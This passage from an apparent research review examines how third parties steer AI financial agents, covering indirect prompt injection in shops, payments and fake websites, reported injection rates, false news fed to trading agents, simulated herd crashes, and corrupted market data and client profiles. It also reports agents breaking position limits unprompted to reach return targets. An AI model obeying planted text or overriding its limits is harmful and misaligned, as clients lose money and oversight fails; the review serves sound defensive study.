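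This imprecision is a bigger problem for the client than for someone trying to steer her agent. A broker that wants its agent to act with a γ of 4 needs more precision than these prompts provide, while a promoter only needs the agent to take more risk and would not care if it took more than intended.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens were for a person instead of the model, the certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and from 9.10 to 7.98 for Opus 5, but stayed at 9.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also didn't react when each token became worth $10 to the person, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up another 0.67 tokens for safety.

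The effect of context also depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the beneficiary in a bare lottery but became cautious with the teachers' pensions. A lottery has an obvious calculation, whereas a story leaves the goal open. Mikaelson and colleagues found that choices were easiest to influence in stories that gave a bad outcome only as a lower number, such as less revenue. In three such stories, changes in wording moved the certainty equivalent (adjusted for the size of the gamble) by 0.15 to 0.24. In some, most of the shift came from one added sentence telling the model to maximise the number.

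Results shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06 in stories that attached a definite consequence to the bad outcome, such as the seizure of a bank. Mikaelson and colleagues think that a clear threshold leaves the model with one defensible rule, which it applies however the question is worded. If they are right, a mandate saying that the client will lose her house if the account falls below $45,000 might hold up better than one calling her "fairly cautious". The researchers did not test this against hostile text, and the result comes from a handful of stories.

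Wording explains much of the remaining variation. Direct commands to adopt an attitude or an emotion caused the largest shifts. Lists of example choices had little effect, and the effects of incidental facts ranged from nothing to about a fifth of the gamble's value. A third party who avoids commands in order to look like an ordinary source may therefore have less influence on the agent's preferences.

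### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's preferences without changing its prompt. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations, and adding the right values to them during this process can change the answer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, recorded 3,000 choices Gemma-2-9B made between gambles and looked for the pattern of activations that best predicted which gambles it preferred. Adding this pattern made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often.

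This method allows finer control than prompting. When Chen and colleagues strengthened an internal feature linked to caution, Gemma moved smoothly from shares towards bonds but kept choosing the $12 million project. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the choice between sooner and later rewards to the middle and upper layers of Qwen3-4B. Their intervention multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger one made the model's writing worse.

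These experiments suggest that models represent risk and delay in ways that influence their decisions, but not that they keep preferences separate from beliefs. Zhu and colleagues found that the patterns they derived from gambles also changed how dangerous the model rated real-world acts such as forging a signature. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to seek risk, it also judged the situations they described to be less risky. Economists try to separate a person's liking for risk from a failure to notice it, but a single change to these models can produce both.

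An outside attacker cannot use these interventions, because they require control of the computer running the client's model. Someone who posts on a forum or runs a shop supplies only text, which changes the model's activations but gives the outsider no way to set them directly. Altering a downloaded copy of an open model would not affect the client's agent either.

### Who wrote the prompt

Most of these studies show that context can change a model's risk and time preferences, but they don't show that a third party can do so. The researchers put their personas, emotions and instructions where the client or the firm running the agent would normally write. Models are supposed to follow instructions from those people, so an agent that becomes cautious when its client asks for caution is working as intended. A third party's text would arrive inside a web page or a news feed, and would have to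 influence the agent despite a mandate to do something different. Many of these experiments didn't test that, because they gave the model no mandate.

Some experiments more closely resemble what a third party could do. The 31 sentences that Mikaelson and colleagues added mostly gave information rather than commands, and three of the four leading models hardly reacted to them. Choukhmane and colleagues found that requests mentioning the wider economy, usually worries about inflation or recession, led GPT-5.2 to recommend saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in shares. A news feed could raise the same worries, but these came from the users, and the model may have taken them as a sign of how cautious the users were. The fabricated news in Wang and Saxena's trading experiments came from outsiders, but it worked by changing what the agents believed about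 a company.

The methods in this section could directly test whether third parties can influence an agent's preferences. A researcher would give the agent a fixed mandate, place persuasive text in a page it reads, and then offer it a gamble with stated odds on the client's behalf. If the text changed the agent's trades but not its choice of gamble, it had probably changed the agent's beliefs about the market. If the choice of gamble also changed, the text had changed the agent's attitude to risk. The test would need realistic scenarios as well as simple gambles, since GPT-5.6 Sol would probably resist the text in a simple gamble by calculating the average payoff, but the text could still change its decision about a pension.

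## Instructions hidden in content

An outsider who cannot instruct an agent directly can hide instructions in a web page, a review or a payment. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced this technique, called indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and described how it could compromise real applications built on language models.

### How a model comes to obey a web page

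Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe a web agent as a loop. At each step t the agent A chooses an action from everything in its history so far:

aₜ = A(hₜ), where hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}

Here x is the client's request, each o is something the agent has observed, such as a web page, and each a is an action it has already taken.

Suppose a client asks her agent to find a bond fund. The agent runs a search, and the software adds the text of the first result to the history that holds her request. The model reads this history as one sequence to decide what to do next. Markers show which words came from the client and which came from the web. An ordinary program could have a rule that stops anything from the web from running as a command, but a language model has no such rule. It uses the markers only as further evidence about how to treat the words that follow.

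Developers train models to prioritize the client's instructions over those on a web page, and this works most of the time. But models learn this from examples and may fail on text that doesn't resemble them. Developers can't solve this by training models to ignore every instruction they find, because clients often want an agent to follow the steps on a form or in a manual. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the client's request, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to.

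The page also stays in the history after the agent has moved on, so an instruction the agent reads while comparing funds can affect the order it places ten steps later.

### Changing a setting instead of taking money

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a typical example of injection, in which hidden text in an email gets an agent to forward a month of private messages. A hidden instruction could instead change how the agent interprets the client's mandate, without visible theft.

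The woman with the mortgage needs her $50,000 in six years. Text on a fund's page could be written to look like a correction to her profile and lead the agent to treat her as a moderate risk-taker. The agent might then put 40% of her money in shares instead of 20%, while still buying only funds she has allowed.

Planted text could do as much damage by changing the time horizon, even if the agent buys no shares. Suppose the text leads the agent to assume she is saving for 20 years, so it buys 20-year bonds that pay 4%. If she has to sell after six years and interest rates are one percentage point higher by then, she will get about 10% less than she paid, whereas six-year bonds would have repaid her in full.

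An instruction could also get the agent to rank one fund first in a list of similar funds. If that fund charges half a percentage point more a year, she loses about $1,500 over the six years. The agent would probably justify its choice with true statements about the fund.

### Attacks that let the task finish

The best evidence that an injection can succeed without spoiling the client's task comes from StakeBench, a test that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026. It runs agents in a working imitation of an online shop, where attackers can change only what ordinary sellers and reviewers can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 attacked runs. Each agent combined one of two browser-controlling programs, NanoBrowser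 or BrowserUse, with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In 1,872 of these runs, the attack came through the shop's content and succeeded 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the agent. In the other runs, the researchers changed the user's own request, which worked 77% to 92% of the time but requires access that a seller or reviewer wouldn't have.

Attacks on the user included unwanted purchases, tampering with orders and disclosure of personal data. They succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in only about 19%. So in at least about 31% of runs, the attack succeeded without disrupting the task. A user who checked only that her order had arrived would have missed these attacks.

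Attacks worked best when the attacker wanted something close to what the user wanted:

| What the planted text asked for | Success with BrowserUse | Success with NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product in the category the user wanted | 71% | 79% |
| A product in another category | 31% | 28% |
| Something other than a purchase | 6% | 28% |

A fund promoter's situation usually matches the first row, because the client has already told her agent to buy a fund and the promoter only needs the agent to choose his. If the pattern also holds for investments, an agent that reliably refuses to send money to a stranger could still be easy to steer toward a particular fund.

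StakeBench's results also suggest that more capable agents will encounter more attacks. When the researchers started BrowserUse directly at the planted text, a purchase attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 71% when the agent started at the shop's homepage. The difference seems to come from runs in which the agent failed before reaching the text. An agent that navigates better will reach the text more often, so it also needs to be better at resisting it.

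Some agents were less likely to follow an attack when other information on the page contradicted it. GPT-5 followed the instructions in one malicious review 56% of the time when the review's star rating matched its negative tone, and 19% of the time when the rating was positive. Gemini followed them 86% of the time in both cases. Such contradictions offer weak protection, because the attacker who writes the review also chooses its star rating.

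The absolute rates are out of date because both models came out in 2025. The researchers tested no defences. A GPT-5 judge scored the runs, though human reviewers agreed with about 91% of its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded.

### A two-cent transfer and two fake websites

Payments, like reviews, can carry injected instructions. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test their security firm, Blue41, ran on Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account with an instruction in the transaction description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a phishing message posing as a request from the bank to log in again.

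Bunq already had filters against injection, but they missed this text because it resembled ordinary transaction data. The test was controlled and had no real victim, and the bank has since fixed the problem. The attack targeted the customer's trust in her bank and did not affect her investments. But an assistant that also advised her on savings would read the same transaction descriptions, and reaching it would cost the sender at most two cents.

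Criminals have also tried injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found by July. In both, attackers pushed fake sites up the search rankings and hid instructions in them from human visitors. One site posed as software documentation and instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attackers. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and the agent paid when using four of them.

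The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the official site and rank it first. This was a real attempt to change a ranking, and the instructions did not mention payment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. A client's agent could use a list of genuine providers to make the same comparison, but it may have no trusted site to check against if the company is little known.

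Zscaler's tests show that the sites could have worked on some agents, but not how many agents visited them or whether any client lost money.

### Injection rates for 2026 models

AI laboratories now publish prompt-injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) have reported Anthropic's figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a later OpenAI figure.

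| Model and month | What the agent does | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browsing the web | Rate per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
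| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, against adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Reading emails, web pages, files and tool results | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Reading outside content | Average over the test | 2.87% | Cross |

The rates depend as much on the agent's task as on the model. No attack on Opus 4.6 worked in coding, but most eventually worked when it operated a computer through the screen. A trading agent that reads news through a broker's connection most resembles the setups in the two OpenAI rows. A shopping agent that clicks through sellers' sites is closer to the one in the browsing row, where the result depended almost entirely on safeguards outside the model.

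OpenAI's rates for direct injection are far lower, at about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol, but third parties rarely steer agents this way.

The best-known outside test is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and model developers. It covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions that worked on several models. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark. But scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection, while other companies' models may have had theirs on. Models that were targets in the competitions also tend to score worse, because contestants tailored their attacks to them.

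### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Crude injections now fail against most leading models. In Anthropic's browsing tests without safeguards, the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, planted instructions succeeded only 14% of the time even against a trading agent.

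Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports that people emailed about 6,000 attacks to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal a secret. He thinks AI labs' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

When the same model operated a computer, attackers beat it in 78.6% of cases after up to 200 attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that the email assistant was explicitly told never to reveal its credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Writing such a rule against steering is harder, because an agent that never let a web page affect its choice of fund could not use the page to find out what the fund charges.

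A low rate for one attempt also says little about an attacker who can try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% attack success rate per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. In practice they are not independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.6, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would rise to 79% after eight independent attempts, but reaching that rate took up to 200. The calculation therefore overstates the danger, though repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the measured success rate against Opus 4.6.

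Adaptive attackers, who change their text after seeing what fails, are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI found that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. It then trained a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks, and its earlier models were highly vulnerable to them. OpenAI used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became much more robust. This is good evidence that such training helps, and that a model can score near-perfectly on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

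Someone who posts on an investor forum usually can't see how other people's agents respond, but he can open an account with the same broker and test the text on his own agent. Once he finds text that works, many other clients' agents may read it, often running on the same model. If those agents also have similar instructions, they may respond alike, so a 3% average success rate may mean that a few texts work on most agents and the rest work on almost none.

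### What counts as a successful attack

Most of these tests measure whether an agent takes an action that the client clearly did not authorise. Gray Swan's benchmark covers leaked data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended financial transactions. If a client told an agent to buy a fund and it bought a riskier one than she wanted, that might not count as a failure in any of these categories. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempts in test environments, so they do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

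StakeBench comes closer to measuring steering because it records whether the agent bought the attacker's product. In a small additional study, Wang and colleagues also measured how an attack biased agents' choice between three packs of the same soft drink. They added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack, and agents' selections of it rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also showed a low rating for that pack, agents still chose it 23% of the time. The picture worked more like planted evidence than an instruction, but comparing how often agents chose each product with and without the attack would suit either.

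StakeBench's 12 types of harm do not include a change in the client's risk tolerance or time horizon. Measuring such a change would also require more than a success-or-failure score. If planted text moves a portfolio from 20% in shares to 27%, that score would either miss the change or depend on an arbitrary threshold. A benchmark could instead report the size of the shift, which matters to the client.

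The form of an instruction also seems to affect whether agents break financial rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in which they could break rules on matters such as position limits, fees or pay. In the portfolio cases, no model exceeded a position limit when the user asked it to. When the user didn't ask but the agent had a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of the actions they took, and two more did so in over 30%.

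The target in that test was part of the agent's assigned task, so the result does not show that a third party could plant one. But it suggests that injection tests could miss the greater danger if they only use planted instructions to break a limit. A planted instruction to aim for a higher return would look like ordinary investment advice, and some models might break the limit on their own to reach that return.

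## False news given to trading agents

False news works on trading agents because their developers tell them to act on news. Training a model to refuse instructions from third parties does little to prevent this, because a false report doesn't contain any instructions.

A false report can lead an agent to sell even if the agent thinks the report is probably false. Suppose the agent expects a share to return 5 percentage points more than cash over the next year, and the arrest of the chief executive would cut the share's value by 20%. The agent should sell if it thinks the report of the arrest has more than a 25% chance of being true.

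### One false item in the feed

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena measured how often planted text changes trades, using roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their attacker could only post text where the agent's news feed would pick it up. The agent was a small program that called OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once for each decision and instructed it to follow price trends. The agent read a stock's prices, technical indicators and news, and the researchers planted one item in the news.

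They counted an attack as successful if the agent's action (α) or number of shares (q) differed from its decision on the same data without the planted item:

Attack success rate = attacked runs in which α or q changed ÷ all attacked runs

Random variation does not explain the results, because the decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with nothing planted. About 95% of the successful attacks changed the action, for example from holding to selling, and the rest changed only the number of shares.

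| What the researchers planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same false conclusion from several apparent sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected facts, presented as all the agent needs | 52.5% |
| A claim that the market's mood has changed, without facts | 50.7% |
| All false or slanted information | 61.7% |
| Instructions that claim authority over the agent | 22.8% |
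| Instructions to disregard its task | 16.9% |
| Instructions to bypass its limits | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| All instructions | 13.8% |

The agent had no tools, so instructions to misuse them could not work as intended. Excluding those raises the rate for instructions from 14% to 16%, which is a fairer comparison with the 62% for false information. But the researchers wrote both kinds of text once and did not refine them, and the tests in the previous section showed that attackers who keep adjusting their instructions do much better. The two groups also overlap a little, since the selected facts came with an instruction to base the decision on them alone.

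Two false reports changed the decision on every stock in every run: one of a chief executive's arrest, and one of the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted to inflating revenue.

Wang and Saxena tested false news about 22 kinds of event, and the agent's new action matched the intended direction in 87% of the successful attacks. In most of the other successful attacks, bad news made the agent drop a planned purchase, which also benefits someone betting that the price will fall. False news about regulators or lawsuits succeeded 67% of the time. Vague talk about the market's mood succeeded 26% of the time, and only about half of those successes moved the agent in the intended direction.

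### Credibility cues and the agent's position

The success of a false report depended heavily on its wording. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the report of the arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Presenting high-scoring reports as unconfirmed cut their success by 60% to 80%. The agent seems to judge a report by how much it looks like breaking news. Filtering out these cues would help little, because real breaking news contains them too.

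However, they tested each report's wording on only one stock, with five runs per version, and their other experiment suggests the opposite. For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating a company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Some agents therefore act on a report even when it names no source. The results may differ because these models already held 300 shares, whereas the agent in the first experiment usually held none.

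The effect also depended on what the agent was about to do. The fake indicators changed 91% of decisions when it was going to hold, but only 12% when it was going to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that fake indicators can give an idle agent a reason to trade, but are less effective against real indicators that already justify a purchase. Concrete false events worked in both situations, changing 69% and 100% of decisions. Partly for this reason, success rates varied more between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, than between kinds of content.

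False bad news had a 0% success rate against agents that already owned the stock, but they had been about to sell anyway, so this isn't evidence that they resist false news. Results from the three newer models show that bad news can very easily make agents sell a stock they own.

The agent checked which company a report was about but not whether the report was true. Reports that named a different company changed its decision only 7% of the time, mostly when the two companies were in related businesses. The strongest false reports still succeeded every time when as many as 240 ordinary headlines were added to the feed. But those headlines were about the wider market, and none contradicted the false reports. A company would normally deny a false report that police had arrested its chief executive, and the experiment does not show how the agent would respond to a denial.

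### Labels and stronger models

In most of these runs, the planted item came at the end of the news and was labeled as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, so Wang and Saxena also tested 12 of their strongest items on three stocks, placing them at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Labelled | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
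| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Judging by the labelled test alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune. It was probably reacting to the label rather than to anything suspicious in the story, although the item's new position in the feed may also have had an effect. The other rates in this experiment may be too low for the same reason.

A larger model resisted only some of the attacks. The success rate of five strong attacks fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored fake indicators, which it could compare with the real ones it was given, but false reports of specific events still changed 93% of its decisions.

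GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better overall, at 45%. It ignored the false events about two stocks it did not hold, but the false events about three stocks it held changed its decision between 33% and 100% of the time. The fake indicators that GPT-4o ignored also changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers could not reduce the variation in GPT-5's answers as they did for the other models. All of these models are now old, but the problem seems to persist, since newer models sold in response to the SEC report.

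### Cautious settings and teams of agents

Attacks succeeded less often on average when the agent followed a more cautious trading policy. Average success across five stocks was 70% on the aggressive setting, 55% on the middle setting and 28% on the conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on the two it was about to buy. An agent for a cautious client may therefore be harder to push into a new trade, but just as easy to dissuade from one it has planned.

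Wang and Saxena also split the decision among several agents. In the star design, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its price pattern and the mood of the news, and an aggregator combines their reports for a trader. In the debate design, three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

| Design | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
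| Debate | 74% |
| Chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader | 28% |
| Star | 9% |

The debate setup failed because the analysts came to accept the false story as they debated, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. In the star setup, the false story also appeared in at least one analyst's or aggregator's output in every run, but the trader received it as one doubtful claim among other evidence and usually did not act on it.

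The star's result does not show how it would handle true breaking news. Without an attack, it chose to trade only one of the eight stocks tested, as did the single agent, so the test could reveal little about whether it had become too passive. A trader that waits for other evidence before acting on a false report of an arrest might also wait after a true one. The extra model calls also take time, which is a disadvantage for anyone trying to trade on news before others do.

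### Higher returns with more risk

Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks to see how false news affects a trading agent's account. Each agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item made little difference to the final balance, so they also ran sustained campaigns. The table compares agents that kept receiving false good news with the same agents without false news. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from the account's peak.

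| Stock | Effect on final balance | Change in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points |
| Average | +$1,309 | +7.9 points |

Five of the six victims ended up richer, although the average gain falls to $590 without Micron. They also took more risk, because each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000, or 80% of what it could spend. The Microsoft investor gained $503 but had a drawdown 16.7 percentage points deeper than it would otherwise have been. A fall of that size could have taken the woman with the mortgage past her 10% limit, and her final balance would not have shown it.

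False bad news had the opposite effect. It cost the agents $309 on average by keeping them out of rising stocks, and reduced their maximum drawdown by 4.1 points. Two months and six stocks are too few to show what such campaigns would cost over time, since who gained depended largely on the direction of the market.

The 62% figure counts changed trades without measuring how good or bad they were. The agent had a trading policy but no client with a time horizon or a limit on losses. Some of the changed trades might have suited a particular client, and others might have been far more harmful than the count alone would indicate. The experiment also does not show that false news altered the agent's attitude to risk, because it included no gamble with stated odds.

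### Altered headlines and slanted stories

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes two attacks that altered real headlines in ways that readers cannot see. The trading system they attacked combined a price forecast with a language model's score of the headlines about ten large US companies. One attack replaced letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so that the model no longer connected the headline to the company. The other added invisible text that made good news seem bad to the model.

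The tests let the attacker alter headlines about one stock on one day in 14 months, and covered every combination of stock and day. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2%. The lookalike letters reduced that return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the invisible text by 3.2. The most damaging attack reduced it by 17.7 points, while one attack raised it by 4.6. A single day could matter this much because it changed what the system owned, which then affected its later trades. The result of any single attack therefore depended partly on luck, so the averages are the better guide. The system still made money on average, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

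The effect of the lookalike letters varied widely by model. They moved returns by an average of 0.5 points with OpenAI's o3, which often recognised the altered names, 2.0 with GPT-5, and 4.5 with FinBERT, a model built for financial text. Altered letters, unlike plain lies, also have a technical fix. A short program that changed them back stopped this attack every time, although an attacker could use substitutions that the program does not cover.

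The attacker in this study has to control the headline, for example as a dishonest editor, which is harder than posting on a forum. Even so, Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model into a wrong trade. The sample is small, and the researchers chose whom to invite.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how fabricated news stories affected trading agents over one month of trading in about 100 stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without a news feed. Real news alone raised its return to 11.6% but also led it to take much more risk, with annualised volatility rising from 14% to 30% and its largest holding growing from 39% to 80% of the account. Fake news cut the return to 5.3% and left the largest holding at 77%.

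An agent that followed a fixed series of steps earned 5.8% when given fake news and never put more than 19% of its money in one stock. The effect of the fake news on its return is unclear. Yan and colleagues call the return close to normal for that agent, but in their other tests it earned only about 1% without an attack. The low concentration of its holdings is better evidence that a fixed procedure can contain the damage. The backtest also left out trading costs.

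Subtler changes to the news had a smaller effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered details in real stories, such as a figure or a cause, and gave the edited stories to an agent that traded Bitcoin for 60 days. The edits changed 27% of the agent's decisions but only lowered its return from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of writing misinformation changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.7%. The share of decisions an attack changes is therefore a poor guide to how much money the client loses.

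Liu and colleagues gave their attacker more power than someone posting on a forum would have. The attacker learned from the agent's past decisions and could alter the agent's instructions. Without access to the instructions, it still changed 23% of decisions. Giving the agent a summary of recent prices and of similar past periods reduced the full attack's success rate from 27% to 18%, so checking a story against the market helped somewhat.

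### Many agents reading one feed

False news is more dangerous when many traders act on it at the same time. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press (AP) account sent US share prices down. The tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m., according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes. Prices soon recovered, but anyone who sold in the first few minutes had already taken the loss.

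Traders could have checked the tweet against the AP's own news wire, where the story never appeared, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Gandel (2013) reported that the episode added to worries about computers trading at high speed, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many of the traders were machines.

Trading agents that run on the same few models and read the same news feed may all sell in response to a false report of bad news. People usually react in different ways. Some doubt the report, some don't see it right away, and some buy, which slows the fall in price. A short seller wants everyone to sell, although market-manipulation law already forbids posting false reports to cause this.

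To test how similarly models react, Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes on the three newer models. DeepSeek sold in 99% of its decisions after the AP tweet, and Gemini in 96%. Luna nearly always held, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. The researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name in the tweet with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Remembering an old hoax will not help a model with a new one. All three models sold every time they read the fake Emulex press release from 2000 with the company's name changed.

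The researchers then put agents that traded like these models into a simulated market for one stock. Each agent held 300 shares at $100 and made a decision every four minutes. The market also had investors who bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value. Without any agents, the false report of an SEC investigation lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300. Each agent sold all its shares in a single order, and together they sold faster than the other investors could buy. With 400 agents, the agents' clients ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held the stock.

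The simulated stock was thinly traded, so crashing a heavily traded one would take more agents. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, though they would all have to hold the same stock and respond alike. Mixing the three models hardly helped, since 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Varying how often each agent made decisions, from every minute to every ten minutes, helped more. This reduced the crash rate for 400 agents to 13%, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

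In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, these crashes never triggered the rule that US exchanges use to pause trading in large stocks. The rule compares a stock's price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough that the average fell along with the price.

Some controls on the agents themselves worked better. Freezing their new orders after a sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for a model to respond, cut the average drop with 400 agents from 9.6% to 1.1%. Requiring a second source before an agent could act on the report removed the agents' effect. But when this check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

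Ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once it has lost a set amount, made price falls much worse. Wang and Saxena tested them against the false report and against two waves of selling that began without false news. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half because each round of automatic sales pushed more agents past their limits. They therefore recommend that agents stop trading and keep their holdings when they reach their loss limit.

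## Corrupted market data and stored client profiles

An advisory agent relies on market data and, unlike the trading agents in the previous section, on a stored profile of its client. Third parties may be able to corrupt either. The agent's tools report current market data, such as a fund's price, volatility and risk rating, and its memory carries the client's profile from one session to the next. For the woman with the mortgage, the tools might supply a bond fund's risk rating, while the profile would record that she needs her money in six years and cannot lose more than a tenth of it.

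False market data and a false client profile can lead to the same purchase. Correcting the data fixes the next decision, but a false profile entry lasts until someone notices it.

### The same conversation with clean and altered data

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an adviser's data is false. They took the conversations of 10 users from *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a benchmark for financial recommendations, and replayed them to agents built on seven language models. In each of a conversation's 23 turns, the agent read the user's message, retrieved market data, could search the news, and then ranked a few stocks from a list of 10 large US-listed companies. It could also update a short profile of the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints.

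Every agent went through each conversation twice, once with clean data and once with altered data. The user's messages were the same both times, so any difference in the recommendations came from the data or from chance.

Each stock had a risk grade r, from 1 for defensive to 5 for speculative, and the researchers replaced it with 6 − r, so Tesla went from 5 to 1 and Procter & Gamble from 1 to 5. To match the false grades, they cut risky stocks' volatility and largest past fall to 30% of their true values and raised their expected returns by half. For safe stocks, they doubled both risk figures and halved expected returns. They also added a fund with triple exposure to the Nasdaq index, labelled it safe, and placed three slanted headlines above the real news.

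The advice changed from the first turn. One user had a low risk tolerance, wanted steady income, had debts and was investing for a short time. With clean data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil, which all had grades of 1 or 2. With altered data, it recommended Simon Property Group, 3M and Amazon, whose true grade was 4. Claude applied the same sensible rule both times, picking stocks graded 2 or lower. GPT-5.2 did better, keeping three of the four safe stocks, while Qwen3-32B recommended Tesla, Amazon and the leveraged fund.

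### Counting unsuitable recommendations

Wu and colleagues measured the harm with a suitability violation rate:

Suitability violation rate = turns in which the agent recommends at least one product above the client's risk band ÷ all turns

The band covers grades up to 2 for clients with low risk tolerance, up to 3 for those with moderate tolerance, and all five for those with high tolerance. The calculation uses the true grades, whatever the agent saw.

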